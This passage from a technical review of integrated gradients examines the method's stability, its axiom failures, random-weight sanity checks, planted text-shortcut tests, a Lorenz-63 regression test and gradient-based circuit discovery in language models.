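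The paper reports that its method is up to four orders of magnitude more stable than integrated gradients. This figure comes from measures that depend on the size of the attributions, which favour a method that spreads them thinly. Dividing an output change of 1 equally among 150,000 inputs gives an attribution vector of length 0.0026, so even a large relative change in it is small in absolute terms. By the relative measure, the improvement under random changes is 4-fold to 84-fold. In a separate test on pet photographs, the new method was less stable than integrated gradients on one transformer, with values of 26.0 and 10.2 respectively.

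The method loses several properties in exchange. Squaring the slopes removes their signs, so a feature that lowers the output can get a positive attribution. For F = 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1) with the zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (2, −1), but the new method gives (0.73, 0.27). The signed version in the table is only slightly more stable than integrated gradients on EfficientNet and MobileNetV4, and it is less stable on ResNet101, so most of the improvement on these networks depends on discarding the signs.

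The new method also violates the dummy axiom, because a feature with a slope of zero still gets a positive share of the attribution. If F = x₁, the attributions at (1, 1) are (0.58, 0.42), even though the model ignores x₂. In an image, each unused pixel would get only a tiny share, but thousands of these shares add up.

Affine scale invariance fails too. Converting pixel values from a 0–1 scale to a 0–255 scale divides every slope by 255, which would make the shares in both examples almost equal unless the user also adjusted the temperature.

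With τ = 3, a feature with a slope of 0.1 gets only 0.3% more attribution than an unused one. The new method still beats integrated gradients on insertion and deletion tests on all six networks, but those tests use only the order of the pixels, so they can't detect whether the attributions are nearly equal.

### Whether the model or the method is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs, and that the results differ because the network itself is fragile. The same argument applies to integrated gradients, which correctly averages the slopes along a different line for each input.

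On this view, smoothing can hide a sensitivity that the user should know about. For |x₁ − x₂|, a gentle softplus brought the attribution of x₁ close to zero, although the original network's output still changes at a rate of 1 for small changes in x₁.

But accurate descriptions can still be useless for making a decision. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. If two scans look identical and get the same diagnosis, but their heatmaps highlight different tissue, the doctor cannot tell which one to follow. Someone able to alter the scan could even change where the doctor takes the biopsy, and the doctor would have no warning because the diagnosis would stay the same.

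Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. Someone studying what the network models, such as a disease, needs the features that the network uses consistently across similar inputs. They suggest that explanations for the second purpose may need to be more stable than the network. A smoothed attribution can serve that purpose if the user knows that it describes a neighbourhood of inputs and not just one prediction.

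The evidence suggests that both the network and the method contribute to the instability. Adversarial training made integrated gradients much more stable without any change to the method. But for |x₁ − x₂|, Shapley–Shubik attributions barely change where those from integrated gradients jump. Some instability may also be unavoidable if attributions are to give useful advice, since Fokkema and colleagues proved that attributions cannot always both offer recourse and change continuously.

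A user with two conflicting heatmaps can make the same change to a disputed region in both images, run the network again, and compare its responses. If the responses differ, the heatmaps may reflect a real difference in the network's behaviour. If the responses match, the conflict is no reason to treat the two images differently, at least for changes of that kind and size.

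## Tests in which the right answer is known

A method can satisfy the axioms and give stable attributions while ranking the wrong features first. Path methods that satisfy seven of the eight axioms can rank the same two features in opposite orders, and a method that gives every feature the same attribution is perfectly stable. To check a ranking, researchers need a case where they already know which features the model uses.

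Some researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a made-up word that determines the label, and confirm that the trained model relies on it. Others train a network to imitate a system whose equations they know, or build a network around a known mechanism. A weaker test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones. Nobody knows the right attributions for the random network, but they should differ from the trained network's.

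### Why deletion scores are a poor substitute

Many comparisons of attribution methods use deletion scores instead, but the values that replace the removed features affect which method scores best.

*Back to the Baseline* proves this with a linear model, F = w·x + b. Replacing feature i with 0 lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, which is the feature's attribution from integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Removing features from highest to lowest attribution therefore makes the output fall as fast as possible, so integrated gradients gets the best possible score. If random noise between 0 and 1 is added to each feature instead, the average change is wᵢ/2, so the best order depends only on the slopes wᵢ and not on the feature values. The paper concludes that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are then the best methods. As described, however, this noise raises the output wherever the slope is positive,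 so the output falls fastest when the gradient's order is reversed.

By the same calculation, replacing feature i with any value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is the feature's integrated gradients attribution with baseline r. For F = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3), replacing x₂ with 0 lowers the output by 3 and replacing x₁ with 0 lowers it by 2, so x₂ should rank first. If x₂ is replaced with 2 instead, the output falls by only 1, so x₁ should rank first. For a linear model, a deletion test therefore measures how well the user's baseline matches the tester's replacement values.

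Deep networks have the same problem. *Back to the Baseline* compares more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs, and their ranking by deletion score changes with the replacement values. Insertion scores rank the methods more consistently, but about 80% of the insertion score comes from images unlike the network's usual inputs. The network also confidently assigns a class to most images made up entirely of replacement values, so those values do not remove all the information.

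### Networks with random weights

In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. They used Inception v3, a large image classifier, and two smaller networks trained on MNIST, with 200 images for each dataset. The attributions from several methods, including integrated gradients, still resembled those of the trained networks.

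Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test for integrated gradients on 50 MNIST digits and traced the resemblance to two choices in the analysis. Adebayo and colleagues had taken absolute values, so a pixel whose attribution changed from positive to negative counted as similar. They had also included the black pixels, whose attributions are zero in both networks when the baseline is black. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two random vectors of positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their entries is set to zero.

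| Attributions compared | Rank correlation between trained and random network |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | About 0 |

The remaining 0.4 comes from the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ in the formula. Even if the slopes are random, this factor tends to give bright pixels larger absolute attributions than dim ones. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by random vectors, the average correlation was 0.424, which explains the whole remainder. They stressed that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy, and agreed that heatmaps need more careful design because people look at the pictures and not the numbers.

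In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) then extended their tests and reported both signed and absolute-value correlations. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the absolute-value heatmaps after they had randomized several blocks of the network. They also trained networks to memorise over 95% of a set of randomly shuffled labels. The digits were still clearly visible in the heatmaps, and they warn that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation.

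The paper uses a linear model to illustrate the problem and gives its integrated gradients attribution as wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)/2. The factor of ½ is a mistake, since it would violate completeness, but it does not affect the argument. With random weights, the attributions are a noisy copy of the difference between the input and the baseline.

Both sides therefore agree that the signed attributions depend on the trained weights, and that an absolute-value heatmap can show the input image whatever the weights are. This means that seeing the bird in such a heatmap is not evidence that the network recognised it.

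Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) cast doubt on the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They proved that attributions made of pure noise score very well, because one sample of noise does not resemble another. They also showed that randomizing the top layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. For example, a pixel that the lower layers ignore cannot affect the output before or after randomization, so its attribution should stay near zero. They concluded that the test should not be used to rank methods. When they compared methods by covering parts of images with blurred patches, Guided Backprop, which had failed the 2018 tests, beat integrated gradients, though that result also depends on the choice of replacement.

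*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the output of every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified changes when the weights are randomized, which is consistent with the signed results for integrated gradients.

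### Planted shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether attributions would help a developer discover that a text classifier relies on a few telltale words. They used two sets of film reviews, SST2 and IMDB, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. To each dataset they added 20% more examples containing made-up tokens that determined the label, in one of three ways:

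- Single token: one token determines the label.
- Token in context: a token determines the label only if a second special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: two tokens appear together, and their order determines the label.

The models trained on the modified data had learned the shortcuts. On test examples where only the shortcut predicted the label, they were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time. The shortcut tokens must therefore matter most in these examples. Precision is the share of shortcut tokens that a method ranks at the top, counting the top token for single-token shortcuts and the top two for the others.

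The tests used BERT, a transformer, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. The baseline for integrated gradients was either a vector of zeros or the vector of one of three special tokens: the mask token, which hides a word in BERT's training, the token for unknown words, or the padding token, which fills out short texts. The table gives precision averaged over the three datasets. Attributions were calculated for the model's raw output score. Gradient length is the length of the gradient vector for each token.

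| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
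| LSTM, integrated gradients, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients, padding baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Integrated gradients found nearly every single-token shortcut in the LSTM and clearly beat the gradient there, but on BERT the gradient beat integrated gradients whichever baseline it used. The zero baseline, which the 2017 paper recommends for text, was the best of the three on average for the LSTM but much worse than the mask token for BERT. On BERT with IMDB reviews, the single-token precision of integrated gradients was 0.99 with the mask token, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding.

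Even the low scores are well above chance. SST2 texts average 20 tokens, so a random ranking would put the right token first about 5% of the time, compared with 29% for BERT with the zero baseline. But a developer who looked only at the top token would miss the shortcut in most of those texts.

Computing the integral more accurately, with 1,000 steps instead of 100, made little difference. With zeros as the baseline, integrated gradients scored the same on BERT as gradient × input on all nine datasets, so averaging gradients along the path did not improve the scores.

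Part of the gap may come from comparing signed with unsigned scores. Gradient length is never negative, but integrated gradients can give a shortcut token a negative attribution, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. This could happen with an ordered pair, where the same two tokens in the opposite order produce the opposite label. The explanation is less convincing for single tokens, which determine the label by themselves. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient's signed components instead of taking its length, its precision on BERT was also low, between 0.34 and 0.46. They did not test an unsigned version of integrated gradients, and they trained each model only once.

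The researchers knew what the model had learned, so this experiment gives better evidence about spotting shortcuts than the spurious-feature tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which integrated gradients was close to chance. But the shortcuts in this experiment were one or two words long, and the results differ so much between BERT and the LSTM that they may not hold for other models.

### A system with known equations

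*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system is chaotic, so small differences in its starting state can grow quickly. Higgs and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

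The equations were known, so the slope of the true future state with respect to each starting value could be calculated. Using these true slopes in place of the network's slopes in the integrated gradients formula gave a reference to compare with the network's attributions. Similar references were built for the plain gradient and for gradient × input.

Apart from one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the attribution methods matched their own references closely. The sizes of the attributions correlated with those in the reference at 0.86 to 0.99, but at 0.19 to 0.33 when the reference came from a different family of methods. The signs matched in 90% to 100% of cases with a method's own reference and in 65% to 76% with one from a different family.

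This result shows that the network had learned slopes close to the true ones. It cannot show that integrated gradients divides the credit correctly, because the reference uses the same formula. The low correlations arise when a user wants one quantity but calculates another. For example, a forecaster who wants to know which measurement error would most disturb a forecast needs the slopes at the current state, and integrated gradients can get the sizes of those slopes wrong even if the network is nearly perfect.

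The attributions also tended to match their references least well in the stable regions of the system, where the forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict well even if its slopes are wrong. The attributions of an accurate network may therefore misdescribe the real system, even if they describe the network correctly.

### Finding the components behind a language model's behaviour

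Researchers also use integrated gradients to find the circuit, or set of components and connections, that produces a given behaviour in a language model. The standard way to measure one component's effect is activation patching, which replaces the component's activation with the value it takes on a second prompt and records the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component, so researchers use gradients to estimate the effects with fewer runs.

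The second prompt serves as the baseline. For example, researchers studying how a model matches verbs to subjects might compare "The parents" with "The parent". They have a reason to choose this baseline, because it is a realistic input that differs from the first prompt in the property they want to study. Researchers who use a black image as the baseline often lack such a reason.

Suppose the activation of a single component moves in a straight line from its value on the second prompt to its value on the first, while everything else feeding into the output stays fixed as in the patching experiment. Completeness then ensures that the attributions for that component add up to the change that activation patching would measure, apart from numerical error.

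Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and used it to compare ways of finding circuits in four language models. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. They kept each circuit active, replaced everything outside it with activations from the second prompt, and measured how far the result was from the full model's behaviour. The scores below average this distance over many circuit sizes, and 0 is best.

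Both versions of integrated gradients used five steps. One moves the model's input from the second prompt to the first, and the other moves the internal activations directly. The single-gradient method, edge attribution patching, uses the slope at only one point.

| Task and model | Random circuit | Single gradient | Integrated gradients, moving inputs | Integrated gradients, moving activations |
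|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Names, Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simple multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

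Mueller and colleagues found that integrated gradients with moving inputs performed best on average, but its lead over the single gradient is small. Over all eleven pairs of task and model, its average distance is 0.068, compared with 0.075 for the single gradient. Without the name task on Qwen, the single gradient would be slightly ahead. The test is also a kind of deletion test in which the second prompt supplies both the baseline and the replacement values. This match favours integrated gradients, but it is deliberate, because the researchers want to explain the difference between the two prompts.

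The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Integrated gradients had the highest score, 0.81, when it moved the activations, but scored 0.71 when it moved the inputs, slightly below the single gradient's 0.73. Activation patching of individual connections scored 0.28, worse than a random ranking, perhaps because they ran it on fewer examples. With only one small model and such an odd result, this test does not settle which method is best.

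### A problem with hidden activations

When the input moves in a straight line, a hidden activation may move unevenly. The version with moving inputs multiplies the activation's total change by its average slope, which gives every step equal weight no matter how far the activation moves in that step. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proved that this can rank components in the wrong order, even if their contributions simply add up.

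Suppose the input t rises from 0 to 1 and the output is 0.8·a + b², where a = t and b = t² are hidden activations. Patching a changes the output by 0.8, and patching b changes it by 1. The slope of the output in b is 2b = 2t², which averages ⅔, so integrated gradients gives b a score of only ⅔ and ranks it below a, which scores 0.8.

Multiplying each slope by the change in activation at that step corrects the error. The result, called conductance, gives b the correct value of 1. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks such additive contributions correctly. In their tests on four language models, circuits found with conductance were at least as stable across new samples of prompts as those found with integrated gradients. Circuits from the two methods reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well, so the ranking error may matter little in practice.

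Better weighting cannot remove all the instability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a component's importance varies between prompts even when researchers measure it exactly, at least for GPT-2 Small on two tasks.

Newer methods have outperformed integrated gradients in several comparisons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested RelP, which calculates a single gradient after replacing the model's non-linear steps with linear approximations. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP beat integrated gradients in almost all settings, using one backward pass through the model instead of ten. They also report that RelP is the best attribution method on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. For sentences without a matching second prompt, they used a zero baseline, which again raises the question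 of what zero represents.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimates of the effects of activation patching with the measured effects. The paper's method adds a correction for how the slope changes along the path. In the hardest setting, it was more accurate than integrated gradients with less than a third of the compute. With equal compute, its error was 1.2 percentage points lower. Both methods estimate the same quantity, so this advantage reflects better numerical approximation and is not evidence against the definition of integrated gradients.

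### Separating the causes of failure

The shortcut experiment best isolates the baseline's effect, because Bastings and colleagues changed the baseline while keeping the model and texts fixed. For single tokens on BERT, switching the baseline from zeros to the mask token raised precision from 0.43 to 0.80, which closed about two-thirds of the gap to a perfect score. The rest of the gap could come from the straight path, the use of signed scores, or the mask token being a poor baseline. Trying other paths and unsigned scores with the same baseline would help separate these explanations.

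Conductance isolates a different cause, since it keeps both prompts and changes only how the slopes along the path are weighted. In the Lorenz-63 study, the low correlations come from the choice of reference, because the same attributions score well against a reference that measures what integrated gradients calculates. In the random-weight tests, restoring the signs removes the resemblance, so much of the apparent failure comes from how researchers displayed and compared the attributions.

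Integrated gradients works best when the user wants to explain the difference between two specific inputs and has a good reason for choosing the second. Prompt pairs meet both conditions. A developer searching for an unknown shortcut has no such pair, because building one would require knowing which words to change.
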